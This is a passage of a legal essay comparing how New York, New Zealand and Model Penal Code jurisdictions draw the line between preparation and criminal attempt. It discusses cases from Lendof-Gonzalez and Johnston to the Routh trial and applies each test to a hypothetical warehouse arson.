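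In *People v. Lendof-Gonzalez*, Feinman wrote for the majority that the evidence of intent was overwhelming but that the defendant's conduct fell short of attempt. The defendant had supplied only instructions, without money, drugs or a weapon, and the prosecution had not proved that the women lived at the address. The majority reaffirmed that New York requires conduct "dangerously close" to the crime and rejects the more lenient substantial step test. Feinman added that in some cases even paying the killer may not be enough.

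Judge Rivera dissented, arguing that the majority could not name any step the defendant still had to take. He was in jail, had given the supposed killer all the necessary information, and was waiting for news.

Stonehouse's case suggests that Rivera's argument would succeed under the last-act test, since Stonehouse, like Lendof-Gonzalez, had left the final step to somebody else. So dangerous proximity, which courts developed to allow convictions before the last act, can also prevent a conviction after it. The test considers the distance to the harm, which may be long even when the defendant has done his part. One justification is that a hired killer still has to decide to kill, whereas Stonehouse's wife would have claimed the insurance money innocently. It is still hard to explain why Lendof-Gonzalez should benefit from having asked a man who was not going to carry out the killing.

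### How near is dangerously near in New York

The Court of Appeals has sometimes been more favorable to prosecutors. In People v. Mahboubian (1989), a dealer had insured a collection of Persian antiquities at Lloyd's for $18.5 million, and an associate hired burglars to steal it from a New York warehouse and return it. One burglar was an informer, and police arrested the men as they unpacked the crates. The court ordered a new trial because the two defendants should have been tried separately, but held that there was enough evidence of attempted theft from the insurers. On similar facts, the English court had quashed the conviction of Robinson, the Oldham jeweller.

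New York's intermediate appeal courts still use the dangerous proximity test, as two recent decisions show. One of them, *People v. Henehan* (Reynolds Fitzgerald, 2025), upheld a conviction for attempted rape after an FBI agent had posed online as the mother of an eight-year-old girl. The defendant came to the house at the agreed time with condoms and a present for the child, and police arrested him when he went inside. The court held that he had come dangerously near to the crime, although the child did not exist.

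The Appellate Division, First Department's *People v Sheard* (2026) concerned a man who had profited from the prostitution of a 16-year-old. After police removed her, he sent her messages from clients asking for her and repeatedly urged her to come back. A jury convicted him of attempted sex trafficking of a child, but the trial judge threw out the verdict. The appeal court restored it in April, citing *Lendof-Gonzalez* for the rule. It explained in only one sentence why the crime was near enough, which leaves the difference between the cases unclear, because Lendof-Gonzalez had also done little except communicate. Perhaps the difference is that Sheard was speaking to the victim herself and could have resumed the business as soon as she agreed.

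Juries convicted the defendants in Rizzo, Hamel, Lendof-Gonzalez and Sheard, and judges then set aside at least some of the verdicts, though in Sheard only temporarily. In these cases, judges used the test to limit liability more than jurors did. But appeals are a distorted sample, because defendants who are acquitted by a jury don't appeal.

### Whether a graver crime justifies an earlier line

The argument for considering the gravity of the crime is based on risk. A one-in-ten chance of a death is worse than a nine-in-ten chance of a stolen bicycle, so a law that aims to prevent harm should act earlier against a would-be murderer than against a would-be thief.

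The gravity of the intended crime is a good reason for the police to step in early, but a weaker reason to convict early. Legislatures already set much heavier sentences for attempted murder than for attempted theft, so allowing earlier convictions for graver crimes would count gravity against the defendant twice. A mistaken conviction would also do more harm, because someone who would have turned back may spend decades in prison instead of months.

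New York's courts do not seem to give much weight to the gravity of the intended crime. They say the boundary "differs with different crimes", but Lendof-Gonzalez planned two murders, and the majority still required him to come dangerously close to committing them. For especially serious risks, separate preparation offences are an alternative, and Holmes mentioned statutes against possessing counterfeit notes with intent to pass them. People can at least know in advance what such laws forbid, whereas a judge who moves the line for a grave crime does so after the defendant has acted.

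### Plans that are harmless until the last moment

Suppose someone has connected a bomb to a button, and the police arrest them just before they press it. If "danger" means harm that is already on its way, there is no danger until they press the button, and the dangerous proximity test becomes a last-act test. If "danger" means the probability that harm will follow, the person was dangerous as soon as they were ready and determined to press the button.

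Holmes and Hand both took the second view. No secret had left Coplon's handbag, but one movement would have completed the crime. This reading is more sensible, because a bomb endangers people before it goes off. Its drawback is that the probability of the crime being completed depends on how determined the person is. Two people with a finger over the same button pose very different risks if one of them is about to lose their nerve. A court can distinguish them only by judging their states of mind, which Holmes had hoped to make less important.

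Police stings raise a further problem because the crime cannot happen. The man in Henehan could not have raped a child who did not exist. Under New York's statute, impossibility is no defence if the crime would have been possible had the circumstances been as the person believed. The court therefore measures how near the person came to committing the crime in the situation they imagined. Holmes would not have gone so far in every case, since he assumed in Kennedy that shooting at a post in the belief that it is a man is not attempted murder. Modern courts have kept his test but given up part of his reason for it, that the conduct itself should be dangerous.

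### The warehouse arson under dangerous proximity

Steps 1 to 3 are preparation, since the person who buys fuel and matches still has to get into the building and arrange the fire. Peaslee suggests that step 4 is also preparation, because the person has stacked the fuel but intends to light it hours later. Holmes required an intention to act without much delay, at a place where the person could do so.

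Step 5 is probably an attempt if the person has reached the warehouse with the matches. The fuel is ready, the target cannot move, and only a few seconds' work remains. Rizzo would not help the defence much, because this person knows exactly where the building is. In People v. Naradzay (2008), which Feinman cites, New York's highest court held that a man had attempted murder when he stood with a loaded shotgun a few steps from his intended victims' property. The case would be less clear if the person were arrested on the road, some distance from the warehouse. By step 6, with the match alight, the act is almost certainly an attempt.

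If the person knew that a watchman slept in the warehouse, the gravity factor would support drawing the line earlier, and a prosecutor could argue that the attempt began at step 4. The case would still be difficult in New York after Lendof-Gonzalez.

Massachusetts has since moved the line for arson by statute. In *Commonwealth v. Mehales* (1933), the defendant was still preparing the fire, and the time for lighting it had not come. The state's highest court held that he had attempted to burn the building, because the legislature had replaced the "narrower conception" of *Peaslee*. Under that statute, the person who stacks the fuel at step 4 is already guilty of attempt.

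## The unequivocality test in New Zealand since 1924

John Salmond, a New Zealand judge and legal writer, thought an attempt should begin only when the defendant's conduct by itself reveals a criminal purpose. His unequivocality test differs from a proximity test, under which courts consider how near the defendant came to the crime. New Zealand's Court of Appeal adopted Salmond's test in 1924, and Parliament abolished it in 1961. Lawyers still argue about the underlying question of whether a court may use a confession, a threat or a criminal record to decide that someone had gone far enough to be guilty of an attempt.

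### A letter, a meeting and a confession

Salmond applied the test in R v Barker. The New Zealand Herald (1924) reported that Arthur Barker had written to a boy and gone to meet him. The boy's father had seen the letter, and a detective and a policeman confronted Barker at the meeting. He admitted intending to commit an offence, and prosecutors charged him with attempted indecent assault. According to another newspaper report, *Criminal Appeals*, the trial judge told the jury to return a formal guilty verdict and referred the legal question to the Court of Appeal.

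The Crimes Act 1908 excluded conduct that was "only preparation" and "too remote" but did not tell judges how to identify it. Salmond took a method from his own textbook, *Jurisprudence* (1902). A 1960 case note, *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, quotes the textbook and finds almost the same words in the judgment. Salmond wrote that an attempt is "itself evidence of the criminal intent with which it is done". Under his test, other evidence of purpose cannot turn an innocent-looking act into an attempt.

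Prosecutors could still use a confession to prove the defendant's intent, but not to make up for conduct that looked innocent.

Barker lost, but the sentencing judge called the offence "purely technical" and gave him a year's probation, according to the New Zealand Herald's *A Technical Offence* (1924). Salmond had said that a man's "words merely" were not enough, yet the case depended heavily on a letter. The letter probably counted because writing to the intended victim was a way of carrying out the plan, whereas a statement to the police only describes it.

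Jacobs connects the test with the objectivist concern about public alarm, which an openly criminal act causes even if the crime fails. She adds that the test is often met at the moment when a police officer with no other information would step in.

### The stopped film

In 1934 the English lawyer J. W. C. Turner suggested applying a test of this kind by imagining an audience watching a silent film of everything the suspect did, stopped at the moment of arrest. The audience is then asked what the suspect was trying to do. The suspect has committed an attempt if there is only one reasonable answer, but has not yet done enough if there is more than one.

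Abrahamson (1988), in *State v. Stewart*, used Turner's film analogy to decide a Wisconsin robbery case. Walter Stewart and another man blocked a man's way out of a Milwaukee bus shelter, and Stewart repeatedly demanded change. Stewart reached into his coat, and his companion told him to put the gun away. A third man then came in and persuaded them to leave. Stewart's lawyer argued that Stewart had only been begging. The court held that a film stopped just before the third man came in would show an attempted robbery.

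A silent film might have shown only two men standing close to a third. The demand for money and the mention of a gun made the purpose clear, so the test must take into account at least the words that are part of the crime.

Turner's image also does not specify how much the audience should know beforehand. A film of someone driving away in a car looks innocent unless the audience knows who owns the car. But if the audience may also learn what the driver told a friend that morning, it is using the outside evidence Salmond wanted to exclude. The Wisconsin Legislature still requires acts that "demonstrate unequivocally, under all the circumstances" what the person intended, and a court can read "all the circumstances" narrowly or broadly.

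### The car battery

New Zealand's courts soon complicated the test. In R v Yelds (1928), the Court of Appeal said it was following Barker but also required the defendant to have "started out" to commit the crime. As *Proximity in Criminal Attempts* points out, this brought back the old uncertainty. An act now had to reveal its purpose and be near enough to the crime, and judges still had no way to measure nearness.

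The test also led to acquittals that were hard to defend. In R v Moore (1936), an elderly man had invited a child into his hut. The evidence of his criminal intent was conclusive, but the court held that the invitation was too remote to be an attempt because it could have been innocent.

In Campbell and Bradley v Ward (1955), a man climbed into someone else's car and admitted he meant to steal the battery. The court held that this was not attempted theft, since climbing into a car can have an innocent explanation. Jacobs adds that the act did not reveal which crime he had in mind. The judge, F. B. Adams, called the state of the law "rather curious". The statute mentioned only remoteness, but he had to apply Salmond's rule as well.

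The case note itself criticised the test for blurring the roles of judge and jury. The statute made remoteness a question for the judge, while intention was for the jury. Under Salmond's rule, a judge who found an act ambiguous could end the case before the jury considered undisputed evidence of intention.

Parliament responded with section 72 of the Crimes Act 1961. It kept the old wording and added that an act may be an attempt if it is "immediately or proximately connected" with the intended crime, whether or not any act unequivocally shows the intention. The addition abolished the unequivocality test but did not define "proximately".

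### From Wilcox to Harpur

The abolition did not settle whether evidence of intention could help a judge decide that conduct was close enough. The Court of Appeal seemed to think it could not in Wilcox (1982), where police stopped the men with loaded air rifles a mile from a post office. As Briggs explains in *Criminal Attempts*, Justice Woodhouse insisted on considering intention and conduct independently. He also said that separate acts of preparation do not change their quality "simply by adding them together". So buying balaclavas, buying rifles and driving towards the post office remained three acts of preparation.

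Lower courts were uneasy about this. In Drewery v Police (1988), an insurance fraud case, the judge suggested that when evidence of intention was strong, the defendant might not need to have come as close to completing the offence. R v Burrett (2003) concerned a plot to kidnap a wealthy Wellington businessman. The defendants had dug an underground bunker to hold him, and police arrested them a few hundred metres from his home. Justice Hammond followed Wilcox and held that they had only been preparing, but said he would have preferred a more flexible rule.

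In R v Harpur (2010), the defendant had sent a woman text messages about sexually abusing young children. With police guidance, she arranged to meet him and said she would bring two young relatives, who did not exist. He was waiting at the meeting place when a police officer arrived instead. The trial judge discharged him, ruling that he had only prepared. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It considered his conduct as a whole, together with the messages, and decided that he had been "lying in wait". It also said that Wilcox had been wrongly decided on its facts.

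The court in Harpur went beyond allowing judges to look at everything together. It quoted with approval a Canadian textbook's remark that courts accept more remote conduct "if the intent is clear". Jacobs finds little authority for this. The court cited the textbook and a Canadian decision that had itself relied on the textbook. She also quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that an obvious intention does not make an act proximate.

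### The man on the lawn

The leading authority is now *Justin Ames Johnston v R* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of New Zealand. One evening in July 2010, a 16-year-old girl's father found Johnston crouching on the back lawn in dark clothes and gloves, near the small outbuilding where she slept. Johnston said he had come to burgle the property, but prosecutors argued that he had come to rape the girl. They relied on evidence that he had watched the property before, on his two earlier convictions for sexual violation, and on what a fellow prisoner and a flatmate said he had told them. A jury convicted him of attempted sexual violation, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction.

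The court reasoned that a judge who ignores intention cannot tell which crime the defendant was approaching, and so cannot judge how close he came to committing it. Ignoring intention would also revive the unequivocality test, which Parliament had abolished. But the court added that a merely preparatory act is not an attempt, even when the intention is clear.

This is a good argument for using intention to identify the target offence, but a weaker one for requiring less conduct when the intention is clear. Knowing that Johnston was heading for the outbuilding helps a court measure how far he still had to go, but does not shorten that distance. The judgment approves Harpur without clearly separating these two uses of intention, so it is hard to tell how far a clear intention can now make up for limited conduct.

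Briggs quotes an earlier Court of Appeal decision in the same case that raises a further difficulty. The court said that "clear" intention refers to what the prosecution alleges, not to how strong its evidence is. When deciding whether the conduct was close enough, the judge assumes that the jury will accept the prosecution's account. A precise allegation can therefore help to get a case past the judge even if the evidence for it is weak, and only the jury then tests that evidence.

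Finn (2017), in *Johnston v R*, thinks that the Supreme Court gave section 72 its natural reading, but worries about people who abandon their plans. He imagines a woman who gets a skeleton key and walks to a street near the house where she plans an assault, then changes her mind and returns the key. She may already be guilty of attempted burglary. Finn argues that she should have a defence of withdrawal, as accomplices in New Zealand already do.

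Johnston still governs the question. The model jury directions in Courts of New Zealand's *Attempts (Sections 72 and 235 Crimes Act 1961)* cite it for the judge's role as gatekeeper. The Supreme Court considered section 72 again in Mesman v R (2023), but the issue there was whether a person can attempt to possess drugs for supply (Hellyer, 2023, *What is an 'attempt'?*).

### A rifle in California and a walk in Alabama

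Two American cases show what can happen when a court excludes outside evidence of intention and when it relies on it. In *People v. Miller* (Shenk, 1935), California's Supreme Court considered the case of Charles Miller, who had threatened, in front of witnesses, to kill Albert Jeans. Later that day Miller carried a rifle into a hop field where Jeans was working with the field's owner, who was also the local constable. Miller walked towards the constable, stopped and appeared to load the rifle. Jeans ran. Miller never took aim, and he let the constable take the loaded gun.

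The court overturned Miller's conviction for attempted murder. Until the constable took the gun, nobody could be certain whether Miller had come to kill Jeans or to demand his arrest. The court said that preparation usually remains ambiguous, "irrespective of his declared intent". It recognised a few exceptions, such as making a bomb, in which the preparation itself makes the purpose plain.

This seems too generous to Miller. He had announced that he would kill a man and then taken a loaded rifle to where the man was working. His threat was also good evidence, because several people heard it and he made it freely.

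The evidence in *McQuirter v. State* (Price, 1953) was much weaker. One night in 1951 McQuirter, a Black man, was sitting in a parked truck in Atmore, Alabama, when a white woman walked past with three children. She testified that he got out, followed her to within two or three feet and later came towards her from behind a telephone pole. He then stood at the corner across from her home for about half an hour and left. He never touched her, and she did not report any threat.

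Police officers testified that McQuirter had admitted, after his arrest, that he meant to rape the woman. He denied saying so and denied following her. A jury convicted him of an attempt to commit an assault with intent to rape and fined him $500. Alabama's Court of Appeals affirmed the conviction, holding that jurors deciding what he intended could consider "social conditions and customs founded upon racial differences", including the fact that he was Black and she was white.

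Under Salmond's test, McQuirter should have been acquitted whatever he had told the police, because a man may walk down a street and wait at a corner for many reasons. But the result depends on who judges the conduct, and jurors whom the law allowed to treat a Black man's presence near a white woman as evidence of rape might have thought that his walk had only one explanation. Excluding confessions would not have removed that prejudice, although a judge applying the test fairly could have stopped the case before it reached the jury.

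### Whether any act is unequivocal

The main objection to the test is that almost no act has only one possible explanation. Even someone who has done everything they planned may escape conviction. In White's case, a son put cyanide in his mother's drink, but on film he could have looked as if he were adding sugar.

Turner's version partly answers this, since he asked for only one *reasonable* explanation, not only one conceivable one. But the difficulty remains in the battery case, because climbing into a car can have other reasonable explanations, and the man was guilty by his own account. Excluding a reliable admission only because the act was ambiguous seems perverse.

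The case for the test is stronger when the admission is unreliable. Police had hit Rizzo, the would-be payroll robber, before he made his statement, and McQuirter denied making the one attributed to him. Similar doubts can arise about boasts, private messages and the reasoning text of an AI system. Briggs warns that strong enough evidence of intention can make almost any conduct look guilty. Judges can exclude coerced confessions under the rules of evidence, but those rules do not help much when the dispute is over whether the defendant said anything.

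A better rule would let courts consider outside evidence but require the conduct to support it. The American Model Penal Code took this approach and required conduct "strongly corroborative" of the criminal purpose. Miller might well be guilty under such a rule, while McQuirter would have a good argument for acquittal.

Briggs suggests another solution, a separate offence of preparation with a lower penalty. This would let the state punish people like Harpur and Johnston without broadening the meaning of "attempt". She concedes that courts would then have to decide where preparation begins.

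### The arson on film

At steps 2 and 3 of the warehouse arson, the audience would see someone looking at a building and then buying fuel and matches. Neither step is an attempt under Salmond's test, even if the police have a signed confession.

Whether step 4 is an attempt depends on how the person stacks the fuel. Cans in a row could be in storage. If the person has poured fuel over rags and piled them against a wooden wall, there is only one reasonable explanation, and this would be an attempt under Salmond's original test. That test can therefore lead to an earlier conviction than the proximity test, although a court following Yelds might say that the person had not yet started out. Salmond's test does not preserve the person's chance to reconsider before nightfall.

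Someone who returns at step 5 may look like an ordinary trespasser, unless the film also shows what they did that afternoon. At step 6, lighting a match beside the pile leaves little doubt about their intent.

Under New Zealand's current law, a confession would help the prosecution at every step, but it probably would not make buying fuel an attempt. After Harpur and Johnston, a court would very likely convict at step 5, when the person has returned to the prepared warehouse intending to burn it at once. A conviction at step 4 is less certain because the person means to leave and come back several hours later.

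## The Model Penal Code's substantial step since 1962

American reformers wanted a test that let courts use a confession as evidence of intention but not convict on a confession alone. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, began drafting the *Model Penal Code* in 1952 and adopted it on 24 May 1962. The Code is a model for legislatures and has no legal force of its own. *§ 27.02 General Principles* notes that most states at the time punished attempts without defining them. Section 5.01 of the Code offered a definition.

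### Section 5.01 and its list

The section treats complete and incomplete attempts separately. Someone commits a complete attempt by doing what would be a crime if the facts were as they believed, such as buying goods they wrongly think are stolen. They also commit one by doing everything they think necessary to cause a criminal result, such as firing at a person and missing. Expecting the result can be enough for crimes that require one. The textbook section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* gives the example of a woman who plants a bomb on an aeroplane to kill her husband. If the bomb fails, she has attempted to murder all the passengers she believed would die, although she wanted to kill only him.

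For an incomplete attempt, the person must have taken a "substantial step in a course of conduct planned to culminate in" the crime. The step must also be "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose", so the conduct has to give strong support to the other evidence of what the person intended. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Jackson* (1977), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers New York, reprints the whole section, including its list of seven kinds of conduct that may be enough:

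- lying in wait for the intended victim, searching for them or following them;
- luring the victim to the place chosen for the crime, or trying to;
- reconnoitring that place;
- unlawfully entering a building, vehicle or enclosure where the crime is to happen;
- possessing materials for the crime that are specially designed for unlawful use, or that the person could not be using lawfully in the circumstances;
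- possessing, collecting or making materials for the crime at or near the chosen place, with no lawful purpose;
- asking an innocent person to carry out part of the crime.

None of the acts listed in the Code is automatically an attempt. If a listed act strongly corroborates the defendant's criminal purpose, the judge may not rule it insufficient as a matter of law, but the jury may still acquit. Conduct not on the list can also be a substantial step. New York's highest court could hardly have freed Rizzo, the would-be payroll robber, under the Code, because he and his companions were searching for their victim, which is one of the listed acts.

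### What the drafters changed

The drafters wanted a rule that applied before the last act but did not punish every act done with criminal intent. In 1960 commentary quoted by the Second Circuit, they explained that the proximity tests were mainly concerned with "what remains to be done", while the new test would emphasise "what the actor has already done". Under the new test, a person could have taken a substantial step even if major steps remained. The drafters expected this to broaden liability.

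The Code's drafters also changed the reason for punishing attempts, from the danger of the conduct to the danger of the person. According to their commentary, which *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* quotes, "the proper focus of attention is the actor's disposition". Someone who takes a substantial step towards a crime has shown that they are dangerous, even if the crime is still some way off. For most offences, the Code therefore grades an attempt as seriously as the completed crime.

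These changes support each other, since what a person has done is better evidence of their character than what they have left to do. But the drafters assumed that a substantial step would show a firm enough purpose, and they did not require proof that the person would probably have gone through with the crime. If people often take such a step and then turn back, the Code will treat them as dangerous when they are not.

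The drafters required corroboration to deal with unreliable evidence, and expected prosecutors to find this requirement easier to meet than the unequivocality test.

### A heroin sale without heroin

Mandujano (1974), reprinted in *Inchoate Offenses*, brought the test into federal law. On 29 March 1973 an undercover officer in a San Antonio bar told Roy Mandujano that he wanted an ounce of heroin. Mandujano made four telephone calls and apparently found no supplier. He said he knew a man who kept drugs at home but would need the money first. He took $650 from the officer and left. About an hour later he came back, said he had not found the man, and returned the money.

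A jury convicted Mandujano of attempting to distribute heroin, and the judge sentenced him to fifteen years. Congress had made this attempt a crime without defining "attempt". The appeals court reviewed earlier cases and stated a two-part test. The defendant must have had the state of mind that the target offence requires, and must have taken a substantial step that strongly corroborated the firmness of the criminal intention. The court held that asking for and taking the $650 was such a step. It upheld the conviction although the prosecution had not proved that his contact existed.

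A court that looked at how much he still had to do might well have freed him, since he had no heroin and no known source. His conduct was also fairly weak corroboration that he intended to supply heroin, because a man who takes $650 from a stranger and leaves may be planning to steal it. He did return the money, though, which a thief probably would not have done.

Most federal courts now apply the Code's test, although Congress has never enacted it, according to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*. *Attempt, Preparation, and Harm* (Hasnas, 2012) finds that most states also use the Code's definition. An exact count would depend on how much of section 5.01 a state must copy to count as having adopted it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt* includes the substantial step and the requirement of strong corroboration but omits the Code's list of examples, as does the New Jersey statute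 that LegalFix reproduces. New York and Massachusetts have kept the dangerous proximity test.

### A bank in Brooklyn and a cash machine in California

Two federal appeals courts have applied the test very differently to people waiting near a bank with guns. In Jackson, Vanessa Hodges planned to rob a Brooklyn bank by going in with the manager when the bank opened. On 14 June 1976 she drove there with Martin Allen, Robert Jackson and a sawed-off shotgun, but they arrived too late to catch the manager. Deciding they needed another man, they recruited William Scott in Coney Island and went back with a second shotgun. Allen went inside to look for cameras while Jackson covered the car's number plate with a false one. Scott then reported that customers were in the bank and the tellers were dividing up the weekend deposits, so the group put off the robbery for a week.

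After her arrest on another robbery charge, Hodges told the FBI about the plan. On 21 June agents watched the three men circle the bank and park nearby several times, once for almost half an hour. When the men noticed the agents, they drove away. The agents stopped the car and found two loaded sawed-off shotguns, a toy revolver, handcuffs and masks.

The trial judge, sitting without a jury, convicted the men of two attempted robberies, one for each Monday, but called the question "a close one". The Second Circuit upheld both convictions, reasoning that either reconnoitring the bank or having the weapons near it could have been enough on its own. Putting off the robbery gave the men no defence, because the Code's defence of renunciation excludes people who merely postpone a crime.

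In *United States v. Harper* (1994), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, reached the opposite result. Trina Harper had worked for Bank of America and for a company that serviced its cash machines. One evening in September 1992, she requested $20 from a machine in Buena Park and left the money in the drawer. She knew this would shut down the machine and bring technicians to open its vault. Just over an hour later, police found her with Aziz Sharrieff and Carlos Munoz in a parked car with a view of the machine. The officers found duct tape, a stun gun and latex gloves, as well as two loaded handguns under a bush a few feet away.

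The court accepted that a jury could find that the defendants meant to rob the technicians, but it reversed their convictions for attempted robbery. Jamming the machine was "equivocal in itself", the robbery might have been up to 90 minutes away, and the defendants had never moved towards the bank or their victims. The court relied on its decision in Still (1988), in which a man put on a blonde wig in a van about 200 feet from a bank. He had a fake bomb and a note demanding money, and he told police he had been about to rob the bank, but the court held that this was not an attempt. It contrasted both cases with Moore (1990), in which a man was walking towards a bank in a ski mask with a loaded gun.

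Federal prosecutors had asked the Supreme Court to review *Still*. In their *Reply Memorandum for the United States*, they objected that the Ninth Circuit required movement towards the bank no matter how near the defendant was or how clear the proof of an imminent robbery. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Harper is hard to reconcile with Jackson. On 21 June one of the men in Brooklyn stood near the bank's entrance, but he looked around and went back to the car. Harper, unlike any of them, had started the process that would bring her victims to her. That closely resembles luring a victim, one of the Code's seven examples. She and her companions were also lying in wait, with weapons nearby. The Ninth Circuit used the Code's phrase but measured how much of the robbery remained, as a court using a proximity test would.

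Even the Second Circuit still considers what the defendant had left to do. In Manley (1980), which Alexi's *What constitutes a substantial step towards an attempted murder?* quotes, it allowed jurors to consider this along with what the defendant had already done.

The best defence of Harper is that 90 minutes gave the defendants a real chance to leave. Acquitting them of attempt did not free them, because the court upheld their convictions for conspiracy, which requires an agreement and only a slight act to carry it out. The men in Jackson did not dispute their conspiracy convictions. Where the line falls matters most for someone acting alone, whom prosecutors cannot charge with conspiracy, but it can also affect the sentences of people in a group. In Jackson, Allen received five years for conspiracy and ten for each attempted robbery, to run concurrently.

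### Rat poison beside a coffee cup

In January 1993 two twelve-year-old girls in Tennessee, Tracie Reeves and Molly Coffman, agreed by telephone to poison their teacher, Janice Geiger, and steal her car. Coffman took rat poison to school in her purse and showed it to another pupil, who told a teacher. Geiger came into her classroom and saw the girls leaning over her desk. They giggled and ran back to their seats, and Geiger saw a purse beside her coffee cup. A jury found that Reeves had attempted second-degree murder.

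The Tennessee Supreme Court upheld that finding in *State of Tennessee v. Tracie Reeves* (1996). Reeves would probably have won under the state's old law. In *Dupuy* (1959), police arrested a pharmacist who had taken a woman to a hotel room for an illegal abortion and laid out his instruments. The court held that this was not an attempt because he had not yet used them or touched her. In 1989 the legislature adopted the Code's substantial step test but not its list of examples. The court in *Reeves* refused to treat the list as part of Tennessee law, but it agreed with the reasoning behind the examples about materials. It held that a jury may find a substantial step when a person has materials for a crime at or near the scene, the person has no lawful purpose for them, and the conduct strongly corroborates the criminal purpose.

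Poisoning shows why a court might not want to wait. Once the poison is in the cup, the victim may drink it before anyone can step in, and the police can do little to protect someone who does not know about the danger.

Justice Birch accepted the new rule but voted to acquit. In his *Separate Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* (1996), he wrote that the girls' conduct did not strongly corroborate an intention to murder, and that they were "not explosive-toting terrorists". His point about age is serious because the Code treats a substantial step as a sign of a firm disposition, but a twelve-year-old can carry poison to school without having seriously decided to kill anyone.

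Later cases widened the rule. Tennessee courts disagreed about whether Charles Fowler had attempted statutory rape when he paid money and said he wanted to have sex with a boy. The Court of Criminal Appeals found no substantial step in 1997. The state's Supreme Court found one in 1999, over a dissent that called the majority's reading "far too expansive". Another dissent in the same court complained in 2003 that the court had weakened the requirement until "any act" would satisfy it.

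### Explicit talk and the use of force

Other federal judges have required more than talk. In United States v. Gladish (2008), a man in southern Indiana had sexually explicit conversations online with a government agent posing as a 14-year-old girl in the north of the state. They discussed having sex and the possibility of him traveling to meet her, but made no definite arrangements. A jury convicted him of attempting to entice a child into sex, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Indiana, reversed the conviction. Judge Posner reasoned that the substantial step requirement is meant to separate people who pose a real threat from people who only talk, and that explicit conversation did not show which Gladish was. Agreeing on a time and place to meet could have been enough.

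This decision gives the corroboration requirement a definite function. Gladish's messages were evidence of what he wanted, so they could do little to confirm that he meant to act on it. Fowler's case is different because he had paid money, though the judges who decided Harper might still have found a payment insufficient. They thought that even making an appointment with a potential victim was not enough for attempted robbery. An appointment may count for more in an enticement case, where persuading the child is itself the crime.

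A substantial step also need not involve violence, even when the target offence does. In Jackson, Scott argued that nobody could attempt a bank robbery without first using force or intimidation, but the Second Circuit disagreed. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *9.4 Attempted Bank Robbery (18 U.S.C. § 2113)* requires a substantial step and an intention to use force or intimidation, but does not require that the defendant actually used force or intimidation.

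That rule created a problem for prosecutors in United States v. Taylor (2022). Federal law adds a further prison term for using a gun in a "crime of violence", which the relevant clause defines as a felony with the use, attempted use or threatened use of force as an element. Justin Taylor had taken part in a planned robbery of a marijuana buyer, whom his accomplice shot dead. The US Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that attempted robbery was not a crime of violence under this clause, because a person can take a substantial step towards robbery without using, attempting to use or threatening force. Justice Gorsuch gave the example of a robber whom police arrest as he enters a shop, before he has threatened anybody. The killing in Taylor's case made no difference, because the Court had to consider what every conviction for attempted robbery requires.

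### A rifle at the sixth green

In 2025, a jury had to apply the test at Ryan Routh's trial for attempting to assassinate Donald Trump. According to the Justice Department's *Ryan Wesley Routh Sentenced to Life in Prison for Attempted Assassination*, a Secret Service agent was patrolling one hole ahead of Trump at his Florida golf club in September 2024. He saw Routh in a hide on the fence line, pointing a rifle at the agent, and fired. Routh fled without shooting. Officers found a rifle with a scope and 20 rounds, armour plates and a camera pointing at the sixth green, where Trump was about to play. Prosecutors also had a letter that Routh had left with a witness months earlier, in which he described "an assassination attempt on Donald Trump" and apologised for failing.

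Routh, who represented himself, told the judge that "the gun was never fired" (Associated Press, 2025). Prosecutors answered that he had taken several substantial steps, including aiming a loaded rifle through the fence with the safety off. The judge let the case go to the jury. In his closing argument, Routh said it was hard to believe that "a crime occurred if the trigger was never pulled" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He also denied meaning to kill anyone and said he could have shot the agent if he had wanted to hurt somebody.

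The jury convicted him on all five counts (Michigan Public, 2025), and in February 2026 the judge sentenced him to life plus seven years. He has appealed, and his lawyers' first argument was due by 15 September, according to WFLA Orlando's *Ryan Routh's Lawyers Must File First Appeal Argument* (2026).

Routh's point about the trigger would have been a good defence under the last-act test, but the Code does not require a last act. His conduct would probably have been an attempt under dangerous proximity too. The difference between the Code and dangerous proximity would have mattered more if police had stopped him earlier. His phone had connected to towers near the golf club and Trump's home several times since 18 August. If officers had found him near the course in August with the rifle, a prosecutor could have relied on the Code's examples of reconnoitring and possessing materials. Under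 dangerous proximity, his lawyer could have answered that Trump was not there.

### Whether "substantial" is any clearer than "proximate"

One objection to the test is that "substantial" is no more precise than "proximate" was. The Second Circuit admitted that the question was "a matter of degree", almost exactly what Holmes had said about preparation in 1901. The results in Jackson and Harper suggest that a court's reading of "substantial step" can matter more than the facts. In a later attempted murder case, the Tennessee Supreme Court judged the conduct by "the totality of the circumstances", which gives almost no guidance to a person planning their conduct or a police officer watching them.

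Supporters of the Code can reply that it has a list. According to Lumen Learning's *8.1 Attempt*, an online textbook, the drafters wanted to simplify the law and prevent arbitrary results. The list helps because it includes specific facts for judges to look for, such as a search for the victim, an unlawful entry or tools at the scene, which the word "proximate" did not. A trial judge can often decide from the list whether a case should go to the jury.

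The reply is weaker where a legislature has left out the Code's list of examples. Even where the list applies, jurors must still decide whether the conduct corroborates criminal purpose strongly enough to convict, and later experiments suggest that they do not apply the test as the drafters expected. Most of the examples also involve a physical place or object, so they are little help in a case like Gladish's. The Code gives clearer guidance than the common law on what conduct may be enough for an attempt, but little more on when that conduct is enough.

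Hasnas objects more fundamentally that the Code removes the protection that the requirement of a criminal act gives innocent people. He discusses a man who hides with a loaded gun in the bushes outside his former wife's house, sees her with another man and goes away. The man has taken a substantial step towards murder if he came to kill them, but not if he came only to look at her, although an observer would see the same behaviour in either case. His freedom therefore depends on whether a jury believes his account of why he was there. Hasnas fears that prosecutors could use this uncertainty to pressure gang members or unpopular minorities. He would require conduct that would alarm an average citizen in the way that an attempted murder does.

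He goes too far when he writes that a conviction under the Code can rest solely on evidence of what was in the defendant's mind. The Code also requires conduct that strongly corroborates that evidence. His example of abuse is McQuirter, a Black man whom an Alabama jury convicted after he walked behind a white woman, but that case came nine years before the Code. His objection has more force against courts that accept weak corroboration. The gun in the bushes supports the theory that the man came to kill, but it cannot show whether he had decided to do so. A requirement of public alarm would protect that man from conviction, but also a poisoner who looked harmless until the victim drank.

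### The fuel in the warehouse

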